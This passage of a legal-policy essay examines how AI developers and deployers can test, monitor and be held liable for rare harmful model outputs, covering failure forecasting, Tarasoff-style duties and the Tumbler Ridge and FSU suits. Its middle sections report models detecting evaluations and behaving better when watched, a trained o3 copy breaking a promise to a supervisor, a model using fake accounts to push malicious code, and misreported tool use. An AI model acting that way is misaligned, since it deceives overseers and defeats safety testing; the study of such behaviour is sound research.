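Jones and colleagues estimate the elicitation probability of every question in a small test, then use the ten highest to project how the maximum will rise as the number of questions grows. They rely on the fact that −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n, where Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds. Each tenfold increase in n therefore shrinks −log Q(n) by roughly the same factor.

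Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one of 10⁻⁴. Asking ten times as many questions has halved the exponent. If the pattern continues, the riskiest of 10,000 questions will have a probability of 10⁻², and the riskiest of 100,000 will have one of 10⁻¹. The developer can therefore expect some user to send a question that gets the dangerous answer one time in ten, although no question in its test of 1,000 had a probability above 10⁻⁴. A probability of 10⁻⁸ is too small to measure by asking the question repeatedly, so in most of the experiments the researchers calculated the chance of one particular harmful answer from the probability the model assigns to each successive word.

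One study used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest probability that any single question among 10,000 to 90,000 would elicit the behavior being tested for. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse when 900 questions were used to forecast 90,000. The forecasts underestimated the probability, which is the dangerous error, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

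A tenfold error would often reverse the result of the Hand formula. The retailer's $15,000 precaution was worth taking because it prevented $30,000 of expected harm, but it would not have been if the true figure were $3,000. The method is more useful when the cost of a precaution and the expected harm it prevents are far apart. Like the rule of three, it also assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions, as they did in the experiments Jones and colleagues ran. They did not study attackers who adapt to the model's answers, and their largest forecasts covered far fewer questions than a popular model receives in a day.

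Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, deal with the problem of resemblance more directly. They take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user. The new model writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the model will misbehave after release. The same grader then checks real conversations with the released model, so anyone with the data can see how accurate the forecast was.

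The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Forecast and actual rates were strongly correlated (r = 0.91 on a logarithmic scale), and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. In 13 cases, this method predicted the direction of change correctly 12 times, compared with seven times using the difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from the previous model. It did better only where rates had changed by half or more.

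The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model used a web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the test set-up and the live product. They estimate that without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

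This kind of test would suit the retailer, which could replay last year's customer messages through a new model before switching to it and read the replies about hazardous products. Outsiders can do something similar with public collections of conversations. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with one such collection, WildChat, compared with 1.75 with OpenAI's own recent data.

Replaying conversations can still miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. The old conversations may also never require an ability that only the new model has.

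### When a model recognises the test

All of these calculations rely on a model behaving the same way in tests as in use. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Passing more of them would not have shown how much the cars polluted on the road. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

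*Evaluation awareness* is a model's judgement, correct or not, that it is being tested. Conventional tests are easy to recognise. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of tests and real conversations and asked it which were which. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of the real conversations. It seems to have recognised most of the conventional tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions.

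Recent models often consider unprompted whether they are being tested, although a model that can recognise a test when asked will not necessarily do so. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs in a pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

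It is harder to find out whether awareness changes what a model does. Anthropic looked for cases in which awareness was connected to a particular choice, using tools that read a model's internal activity. It found them in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A court would need to know whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the company did not report this.

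Some researchers have answered the question for particular models by changing a model's awareness of being tested and observing its behaviour. Anthropic suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the model then mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more. Strengthening the awareness reduced covert harmful behaviour. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic report on a similar experiment that used random changes to the model's activity as a control. Suppressing one feature associated with testing moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while the random changes had much smaller effects. This makes it less likely that the misbehaviour came merely from damage to the model.

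A simpler experiment changes only the prompt. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting illicit shortcut, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line cut Claude Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. If it holds more widely, a developer that measured a 7% rate in an obvious test could see a rate about five times as high in use.

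But awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six models did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. The agents' results moved substantially in one direction when the stated objective was correct and in the other direction when it was wrong.

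This suggests that a model's guess about what the tester wants may matter more than its recognition of the test. An experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, supports that reading. 钛媒体's *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”* (2026) describes how the researchers made two copies of a late training version of OpenAI's o3 and trained them on documents with opposite claims. One set of documents stated that the company's leaders valued honesty but the automated grader rewarded finishing the task, even by lying. The other set stated the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to edit a file that it needed to edit to finish its task. The copy trained to believe that the grader rewarded finishing broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the other copy.

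Good behaviour in a test is hard for a court to interpret because it now has two possible explanations. During an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of the test. If Anthropic and a government institute with privileged access cannot agree, a court is unlikely to settle the question from the test results alone.

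A developer also cannot easily claim that it did not foresee the problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. The disclosure is to the company's credit, but a plaintiff could use it to show that the company knew its clean results might be misleading.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters most for conduct that it might adjust to suit an observer, such as cheating, deceiving people or getting round restrictions. It matters much less for factual errors. A chatbot that recommends bleach and descaler has made a mistake about chemistry and will probably make the same mistake whether or not it recognises a test. The retailer's 400 questions are therefore better evidence about poisonings than a developer's deception tests are about deception.

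### Realistic tests and independent methods

There is some evidence that developers can make tests harder to recognise. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, GPT-5.2 classified 5.12% of the records as tests, almost the same share as for live traffic. Agents are harder to test this way because they read files and send commands to systems that change. The researchers had another model imitate those systems and asked a third to pick out the real record from each pair. At first, the third model mistook the simulation for the real record only 11.6% of the time. Once the imitation could draw on the original conversation, a copy of the code and examples of past commands, the figure rose to 49.5%, so the third model did little better than guessing.

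A test like this avoids the exam-style format that lets models recognise most tests. But it covers only situations that have already occurred in ordinary use, and the most worrying conduct may require an unusual opportunity. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that researchers have to compare a model's behaviour in a test with its behaviour in deployment to confirm that the test is realistic, which they cannot do before release. Williams and colleagues could make the comparison because GPT-5.2 was already in use. Their result is reassuring about the next model only if that model is no better at telling tests from deployment.

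A developer can also combine several methods, so that a fault goes undetected only if all of them miss it. How much this helps depends on whether the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose a developer uses three methods and each misses 30% of serious faults. If the misses are independent, all three will miss a given fault only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Now suppose that the model recognises all three tests and hides the same fifth of its faults in each. Each method can still miss 30% of faults, made up of the hidden fifth and one in eight of the rest. But together the three now miss about 20%, and adding a fourth method that the model also recognises would hardly help.

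A developer with three sets of exam-style questions has less evidence than one with a single set, a replay of real conversations, and an experiment that repeats the test with the model's evaluation awareness suppressed. That experiment needs white-box access, so a deployer can't run it. But the deployer can replay its own customers' messages and ask what the developer did about evaluation awareness.

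These measures restore much of the support for premise 3 for faults that are fairly common and appear in ordinary use, but much less for a rare fault that appears only when a model has an unusual opportunity and its input suggests that nobody is watching.

### How good a result must be

Even if the tests are realistic and the upper bound on the failure rate is sound, someone has to decide whether that bound is low enough, which depends on how much harm each failure does. A deployer could tolerate 30,000 clumsy jokes a day but not 30,000 recipes for chlorine gas.

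The Hand formula gives one way to decide, but it stops being useful when a single failure could be catastrophic. In the earlier example, a disaster would cost $200 billion. After 300 million clean runs, the developer can rule out failure rates above one in 100 million. At that rate, the expected harm would still be $2,000 per conversation, more than almost any conversation is worth. Clean runs alone can't justify a release in this case, because the developer couldn't afford enough of them. The developer needs other evidence, such as good reason to think that the model lacks the ability to cause the disaster, or that other safeguards would stop it.

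Another way to set a threshold is to compare the machine with whatever it replaces. The idea is most developed for self-driving cars. In *A Roadmap for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017), Mark Geistfeld proposed judging them by their aggregate performance in testing. All the cars in a fleet run the same software, so their combined record shows how well that software drives. If tests before sale show that the fleet is reasonably safe overall, and the manufacturer warns people about the remaining risk, a crash by a car that was working as designed would not in itself prove the design defective, and a court would not have to find out why the software misjudged a particular motorcyclist.

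Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles with the aim that authorised vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". That is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones.

Meeting such a standard by testing alone would be slow. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how slow, using the 2013 American traffic death rate of about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers, by the rule of three. That would take a hundred cars about twelve and a half years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A fleet with a good overall record can also pose a new danger, for example if its cars avoid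 most ordinary crashes but hit more cyclists.

Still, risk is easier to measure in driving than in conversation. Cars do one kind of task, governments count miles and deaths, and there are decades of records on human drivers for comparison. A general-purpose model might explain a lease one minute and comfort a bereaved person the next. The natural comparison is a lawyer for the first task and a friend for the second, but many users would otherwise have asked a search engine or nobody. A conversation is also a poor unit of risk, because most conversations could not hurt anyone, and a developer could lower its average harm per conversation by attracting more people with harmless requests, such as help with poems.

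Many of these tasks have no record of human performance for the model to match. For example, nobody knows how often shop assistants tell customers to mix bleach with descaler. Some of the most serious risks also have no human equivalent, because no human adviser talks to millions of strangers at once, including the few who want help with a crime.

A deployer often has a better basis for comparison than the developer, because the deployer uses the model for a narrower purpose. Suppose a hospital's own staff rank an urgent patient too low in one decision out of 500. If its scheduling agent handles 1,500 decisions from past surgical lists without making that mistake, the rule of three supports a claim that the agent makes it no more often than the staff do, provided that the old lists resemble the new ones. The hospital should also compare how serious the mistakes are, since the agent might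 take a patient off the list when staff might only put the patient two places too low.

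## Monitoring after release

Tests cannot rule out rare failures in a heavily used model, so some may first appear after release, when someone could notice them. Part of the duty of care therefore shifts from preventing failures to noticing them quickly and stopping them. This is why premise 3 assumes that someone keeps monitoring the model.

### How much monitoring can make up for

Suppose a fault produces a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A developer would need about 3 million realistic test runs to have a 95% chance of finding it before release. If the released model handles 100 million conversations a day, it would give about 100 dangerous answers daily. If one in 50 of those answers seriously injures someone, about two people would be injured each day until the developer corrects the fault.

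A developer that checks a random 1% of conversations should catch about one of these answers a day. If it takes two more days to fix the fault, about six people will have been injured. If it waits a month for complaints to arrive, 60 people will have been injured. Monitoring also avoids a weakness of testing, because it examines the conversations people actually have.

The retailer gains less from monitoring. It gets about 1,000 questions a year about hazardous products, or about 20 a week, so it can afford to have someone read every answer. But a customer may mix the chemicals within minutes, and the first dangerous answer may put someone in hospital before anyone reviews it. This problem is much worse when the possible harm is a catastrophe. Monitoring can then help only if there are visible warning signs first, such as weeks of suspicious questions from one account.

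### The parts of a monitoring programme

Monitoring starts with logging. The retailer should keep each question and answer, along with the model version and standing instructions in use at the time. A hospital with a scheduling agent also needs a record of what the agent did, such as which operations it moved, because the agent's written explanation may not match its actions.

Nobody can read 100 million conversations a day, so developers use automated classifiers, programs that score each conversation for signs of a particular danger. For the retailer, a filter for answers that name two hazardous products would be enough. People then review the flagged conversations and can recognise a chemistry teacher or a crime novelist. They should also read some unflagged conversations to find out what the classifier misses.

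Reviewers need thresholds for action, preferably written before a difficult case arrives. The retailer might block a topic after one confirmed dangerous answer and switch off the chatbot after two in a week. Through incident reporting, the retailer tells the developer what it found, and the developer tells every other business using the model. The last step is to withdraw the model from service or roll it back to an earlier version. Rollback works only if the firm has kept the earlier version and knows that it lacks the fault.

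Developers and deployers can do different parts of this work. A developer that publishes its weights loses most of its share.

| Step | Developer that hosts the model | Deployer | Developer that has published the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Can record conversations across all its customers, unless contracts forbid it | Can record its own service, including the model's actions there | Cannot record use of other people's copies |
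| Classifiers | Can find patterns too rare for one deployer to notice | Can look for hazards specific to its business | Can publish a classifier but cannot make anyone run it |
| Human review | Can employ specialists in violence or weapons | Has staff who know the products or patients | Sees only what people send it |
| Thresholds for action | Can restrict or suspend accounts | Can restrict its own service | Has little beyond the terms of its licence |
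| Incident reporting | Can alert every deployer | Can alert the developer and its own customers | Can still collect reports and publish warnings |
| Withdrawal or rollback | Can change the model for everyone | Can switch it off or change supplier | Can offer a corrected version but cannot recall old copies |

A hospital that runs a published model on its own computers can still do everything in the deployer's column. But a person who downloads the model to misuse it has no reason to monitor anything. The developer should therefore require stronger test results before it publishes the weights, since it cannot rely on correcting mistakes later.

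A firm can have every part of such a programme and still miss a lot. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal AI agents. OpenAI has since extended that monitoring.

### The duty to warn after sale

American law has long expected some sellers to act on what they learn after a sale. Under section 10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a seller is liable for harm caused by its failure to give a later warning if a reasonable person in its position would have given one. Such a person would do so if four conditions hold:

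1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. It can identify the people who need the warning and can assume they are unaware of the risk.
3. It can get the warning to them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

The rule applies even if the product was not defective when sold, so a developer that tested its model thoroughly before release may still have to warn customers afterwards. Suppose the developer learns in March that its model recommends adding descaler to bleach. The developer has contact details for every business that pays for the model and can write to the retailer that afternoon. If it doesn't warn the retailer and a customer breathes chlorine gas in May, all four conditions seem to hold. A developer that published its model's weights may not know who has them, but it could still post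 a prominent notice where people download the model.

Whether a chatbot is legally a "product" is contested. The question may matter less here than elsewhere, because section 10 uses the same reasonable-person standard as negligence.

The official comments to section 10 treat constant monitoring for problems as too burdensome for most sellers, who usually learn of dangers from reports, though a serious suspicion may require them to investigate. Drug companies are the main exception, as courts expect them to keep watching for side effects. A developer that hosts its model is closer to a drug company than to most sellers, and it may even find monitoring easier than a drug company does because the conversations pass through its own computers.

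Section 11 of the same Restatement is more lenient about recalls. A seller is generally liable for failing to recall a product only if the government ordered the recall, or if the seller started one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. Recalling a million cars is very expensive, and many owners never respond. Restoring last month's version of a hosted AI model may take an hour, so the practical case for leniency is much weaker.

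### The *Tarasoff* duty

Monitoring sometimes reveals that a person is dangerous. American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976).

In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university hospital in Berkeley that he was going to kill a young woman. He did not name her, but the psychologist could easily have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar. They held him briefly, thought he seemed rational, and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and Poddar killed her two months later.

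The California Supreme Court held that her parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her. If a therapist concludes, or by the standards of the profession should have concluded, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That might mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. The duty arose from the therapist's special relationship with the patient.

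The same court soon limited the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood, and he then killed one. The court found no duty to warn, because he had not threatened any identifiable child. California's legislature later restricted therapists' liability to cases where the patient communicates a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

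### The Tumbler Ridge suits

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people, six of them children, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and then killed herself. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for conversations about gun violence.

*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations by victims and their families that OpenAI's investigators then found "a credible threat of gun violence against real people" and recommended telling the Canadian police. The plaintiffs say that superiors overruled the investigators, that OpenAI closed the account without contacting anyone, and that the shooter opened a second account and continued to use ChatGPT. Families and victims filed seven suits in California in April. People who had been at the school filed thirty more in September, blaming the company's public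 relations officials for the decision not to tell the police.

OpenAI agrees that it banned the account and did not tell the police, but it denies that public relations influenced the decision and says it did not know about the second account until after the shooting. It says the conversations did not meet the threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson, the law firm leading the victims' cases. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police.

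Most of the monitoring programme therefore seems to have worked. OpenAI had logs, its classifier flagged the account, and people reviewed it. The dispute is mainly about the threshold for action. A firm that strictly requires a threat to be "imminent" will not report someone planning an attack that may be months away.

The province of British Columbia also sued in September. Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting* reports that its complaint makes the same allegation about the rejected recommendation. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia's courts, where the witnesses and records are.

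OpenAI has asked the federal court in California to dismiss the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, arguing that it had no duty to warn police. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's argument that it does not have the "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist" whose patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. OpenAI filed the motion weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026).

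The defence has good arguments. A therapist has professional training and meets each patient in person, while a chatbot company has millions of users it has never met, some of whom write violent fiction. If the conversations named no intended victim, *Thompson* also helps OpenAI. But OpenAI employed people to assess threats, and they had allegedly assessed this one. The court in *Tarasoff* cared about what the therapist knew and could do. A company that has read a user's private plans and can call the police resembles the therapist in both respects.

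The plaintiffs can partly avoid this dispute. In *Brown v. USA Taekwondo* (2021), the California Supreme Court confirmed that people who sue over a failure to protect them generally need a special relationship, unless the defendant created the danger. The victims say that ChatGPT helped the shooter and accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting her. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) describes magazine reports that the chatbot advised her on getting around its safeguards and on improving a 3D-printed ammunition device she had made. If the plaintiffs prove this, their complaint is about OpenAI's product as well as the company's silence.

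OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting selectively. It says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These figures are evidence that the safeguards often worked. They also suggest there was a lot of warning, since a user who receives 1,800 refusals is unusual. A monitoring programme could easily count refusals.

The plaintiffs might also cite OpenAI's stated policy of telling the police about imminent and credible threats. American courts sometimes hold a firm liable for carelessness in a protective task it chose to take on. But the plaintiffs would normally have to show that the carelessness increased the danger or that someone relied on the firm's protection. Reliance would probably be hard to show, because few people in Tumbler Ridge are likely to have known about the policy.

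Causation may be harder to prove than duty. The plaintiffs must show that a call to the police in June 2025 would probably have prevented an attack the following February. In *Tarasoff*, the police did receive a warning, but they released the man who later killed Tatiana Tarasoff.

On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal the chat logs as a whole and allowed only narrow redactions. She described ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as a central issue in the cases. She did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone a duty.

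### The Florida State University suits

A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba was killed, is suing several OpenAI companies and the accused gunman, a student at the university, in federal court in Tallahassee. According to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Joshi's *Complaint* alleges that the student asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, and that OpenAI should have built the product to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. A second plaintiff's claim, the *Madison Askins complaint* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT "actively assisted and encouraged" the attack.

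OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss Joshi's suit. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. Joshi has also had to argue that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, the court does not seem to have ruled on whether OpenAI owed a duty.

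The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs say OpenAI detected a threat and did too little about it, whereas Joshi says it failed to detect one. Thousands of students might ask when a student union is busiest, perhaps because they want a quiet lunch. The question becomes alarming only alongside other messages, so Joshi would need to show that a reasonable monitoring system would have connected the messages in time.

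Florida law is also less favourable to a claim based on *Tarasoff*. A Florida appeal court declined to follow it in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), partly because psychiatrists cannot reliably predict violence. But under *McCain v. Florida Power Corp.* (1992), anyone whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people within it. Joshi is therefore likely to have a stronger case if she can show that ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly, rather than relying only on OpenAI's failure to call the police.

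### False alarms, privacy and cost

A duty to report dangerous users would also affect people who are not dangerous. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot in a year and 100 of them are seriously planning an attack. A classifier flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the other users. Human reviewers then refer 80% of the flagged planners to the police, along with 1% of the people flagged by mistake.

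| Stage | People planning an attack | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Use the chatbot | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 90 | about 100,000 |
| Referred to the police | 72 | about 1,000 |

Only about one referral in fifteen concerns a real plan, even though the classifier and the reviewers are both fairly accurate. This example is not pessimistic. If the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000 conversations instead of one in 1,000 users, a developer with 100 million conversations a day would get 100,000 daily false alarms.

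At $50 a review, the reviewers cost about $5 million a year. If each mistaken police visit does $10,000 of harm, mostly in fear and wasted police time, the 1,000 visits bring the total burden to $15 million. If the 72 correct referrals prevent two attacks that would each have caused $30 million of harm, the programme prevents $60 million of harm for $15 million, so the Hand formula requires it. But if the reviewers refer 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, there are 10,000 mistaken visits, the burden rises to $105 million, and the formula no longer requires the programme. The reviewers' care therefore matters at least as much as the classifier.

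OpenAI has raised the same concern. Edelson quotes its statement that frequent referrals could cause "distress" to a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

Monitoring also intrudes on users' privacy. People tell chatbots about illness, debt and thoughts of suicide, partly because they do not expect a stranger to read what they write. Justice Clark, dissenting in *Tarasoff*, feared that patients who expected their therapists to report them would stop confiding, and that the loss of treatment would lead to more violence. Chatbot users can just switch to a different model. According to OpenAI, the Tumbler Ridge shooter complained about the newer versions of ChatGPT, said she would use another AI model, and then cut her use by more than 90%. A user who switches to a downloaded model may not be monitored at all.

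Privacy law is probably not a complete defense to a claim that a company should have called the police. In the sealing dispute, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, which restricts disclosure of users' electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Even where the Act applies, it allows a provider to disclose messages if the provider believes in good faith that there is an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury.

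### When knowledge creates a duty to act

A developer that monitors its users learns things it may then have to act on. OpenAI can say it did not know in Florida, but it can hardly say so about Tumbler Ridge, where much of the case against it comes from its own logs and its staff's discussions. Regulators want such records too. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that British Columbia's privacy commissioner ordered the company to produce documents, and that OpenAI is fighting the order in court.

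A developer gets only partial protection from not monitoring its model, because constructive knowledge includes what reasonable monitoring would have revealed. The law can also reduce the legal risk of knowing about a danger. In *Tarasoff*, the court said that a therapist who makes a reasonable judgment is not negligent just because it turns out to be wrong. A developer could claim similar latitude if trained reviewers applied a sensible threshold and recorded their reasons. Its claim would be much weaker if, as the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs allege, executives overruled the reviewers to protect the company's reputation.

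A developer can also have a duty to act without having a duty to call the police. After closing an account for planning violence, it could look for signs that the same person has opened another, and send any match to the reviewers who handled the first. People could evade this check by changing their email address and device. But the burden is small and the check doesn't risk sending police to an innocent person's home, so it is much easier to justify under the Hand formula than a police referral. A jury could therefore accept OpenAI's decision not to call the police in June 2025 as reasonable and still find that the company should have noticed when the same user came back.

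## Industry custom and professional standards

Premise 4 is that courts can tell whether testing was adequate. Suppose the customer who breathed chlorine gas sues the retailer, and the jury hears that the retailer asked its chatbot 400 questions before launch. No statute sets the right number, and few jurors have tested a chatbot, so the lawyers will probably start with how other retailers test theirs.

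American courts normally treat custom, meaning what firms in an industry ordinarily do, as evidence of reasonable care that a jury can accept or reject. A firm will find it hard to explain why it skipped a test that all its competitors run, because their use of the test shows that it was available and affordable. Following custom gives a firm a decent defence, but the jury may still decide that the whole industry was careless.

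### Tugs without radios

Learned Hand had dealt with industry custom fifteen years before the *Anna C* case, in *The T. J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs left Norfolk, Virginia, for New York in March 1928, each towing three coal barges. The weather looked fair as they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have taken shelter. A gale blew up the next morning, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. Radio weather reports would have warned the tugs in time, but neither had a working receiver.

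In the passage reproduced on Whitney's economics course page, Hand found that only one towing line supplied radios. The others relied on crew members to bring their own sets, which Hand called "partly a toy". He still held the tugs' owner liable, because an adequate radio was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. He wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

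The trial judge had thought radios almost universal on such tugs. He and Hand seem to have disagreed mainly about whether a sailor's own radio counted as part of the industry's practice. The same question arises with AI. Many firms may have an engineer who tries a few dangerous questions the night before a launch, but that is weak evidence that testing for dangerous answers is industry practice.

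### An eye test for younger patients

Two eye specialists in Washington state fitted Barbara Helling with contact lenses in 1959. She went back several times in the 1960s with problems they attributed to the lenses. In October 1968 one of them measured her eye pressure for the first time and found glaucoma. She was 32 and had lost almost all her peripheral vision.

Experts for both sides agreed that eye specialists did not routinely give this test to patients under 40. Only about one in 25,000 people in that age group had the disease, compared with 2% to 3% of older people. The jury found for the doctors. But the state's highest court, in *Helling v. Carey* (Hunter, 1974), relied on Hand's reasoning about the tugs and held the doctors negligent as a matter of law. The test was simple, harmless and fairly cheap, and the damage it could have prevented was irreversible.

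The court did no arithmetic, but under the Hand formula its decision depends partly on how often patients are tested. Suppose each test costs $10, and 2% of patients get a false alarm that leads to $200 of further examinations. Testing 25,000 younger patients once would then cost $350,000 ($250,000 for the tests and $100,000 for the false alarms). If losing most of one's sight at 32 is a loss of $1 million, that round is worth its cost. Testing everyone every year for ten years would cost $3.5 million, which is more than the loss. Justice Utter, who agreed with the result, noted that permanent damage takes five to ten years of raised pressure. A test every five years might therefore be enough, at a cost of $700,000 over the decade.

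Utter was uneasy about calling the doctors careless when they had done everything their profession required. He thought the court was in effect imposing something close to strict liability, because the doctors could have prevented the harm and an innocent patient should not have to bear it.

Some AI tests resemble the glaucoma test in Helling. Asking a shop's chatbot what to mix with bleach is cheap and harmless, and a dangerous answer proves that the chatbot can give dangerous advice. A court could reasonably require that test even if no retailer ran it. The court would have much less reason to require a new test for deception, because experts may disagree about whether the test measures deception.

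### Where the profession sets the standard

*Helling* is unusual because in most American malpractice cases, doctors are negligent only if they depart from the established practice of their profession. Choi explains that this customary-care standard also protects a doctor who follows a minority school of thought, even if most doctors strongly disagree with it. Washington's legislature later passed a statute on the standard of care for doctors, but the state's highest court held in *Gates v. Jensen* (1979) that the *Helling* rule still applied.

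English law also gives professionals considerable protection. In 1954 John Bolam had electroconvulsive therapy for depression at a London hospital. The doctor gave him no muscle relaxant, and the convulsions fractured his hips. Some doctors used relaxants, while others thought the drugs carried their own risks. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), the judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper. The jury found for the hospital.

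In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added a condition by holding that a judge may reject expert opinion that has no logical basis, though it expected this to happen rarely. A two-year-old boy in hospital had trouble breathing, and the doctor did not come when a nurse called her. His heart stopped, and he suffered severe brain damage. The doctor said that she would not have put a tube into his windpipe even if she had come, and experts disagreed about whether that decision would have been proper. The House of Lords accepted the hospital's experts.

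English courts apply the same approach to other skilled occupations. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that this approach will remain central when a doctor uses AI or decides not to. For example, a radiologist who ignores a good tumour-detecting system may be negligent if the decision does not stand up to logical analysis, even if some colleagues would have done the same.

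### What AI developers do

By 2026, the largest AI developers share many practices for releasing a new model. They publish safety frameworks, which name the dangerous abilities they look for and the safeguards they will add if a model has them. Before release, they test whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computers, bring in outsiders to red-team it, and report results in a system card. Government institutes and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research also test some models. A developer that released a powerful model without doing any of this could cite few competitors' practices in its defence.

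In May 2024, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks. But in 2025 Google published the model card describing Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety tests about three weeks after releasing the model, and xAI took about six weeks to publish one for Grok 4. California and New York have since passed laws requiring the largest developers to disclose their safety measures. In an interview with Consumer Finance Monitor, Mark Geistfeld said he hopes disclosure will let courts compare what different laboratories do and encourage "a race to the top".

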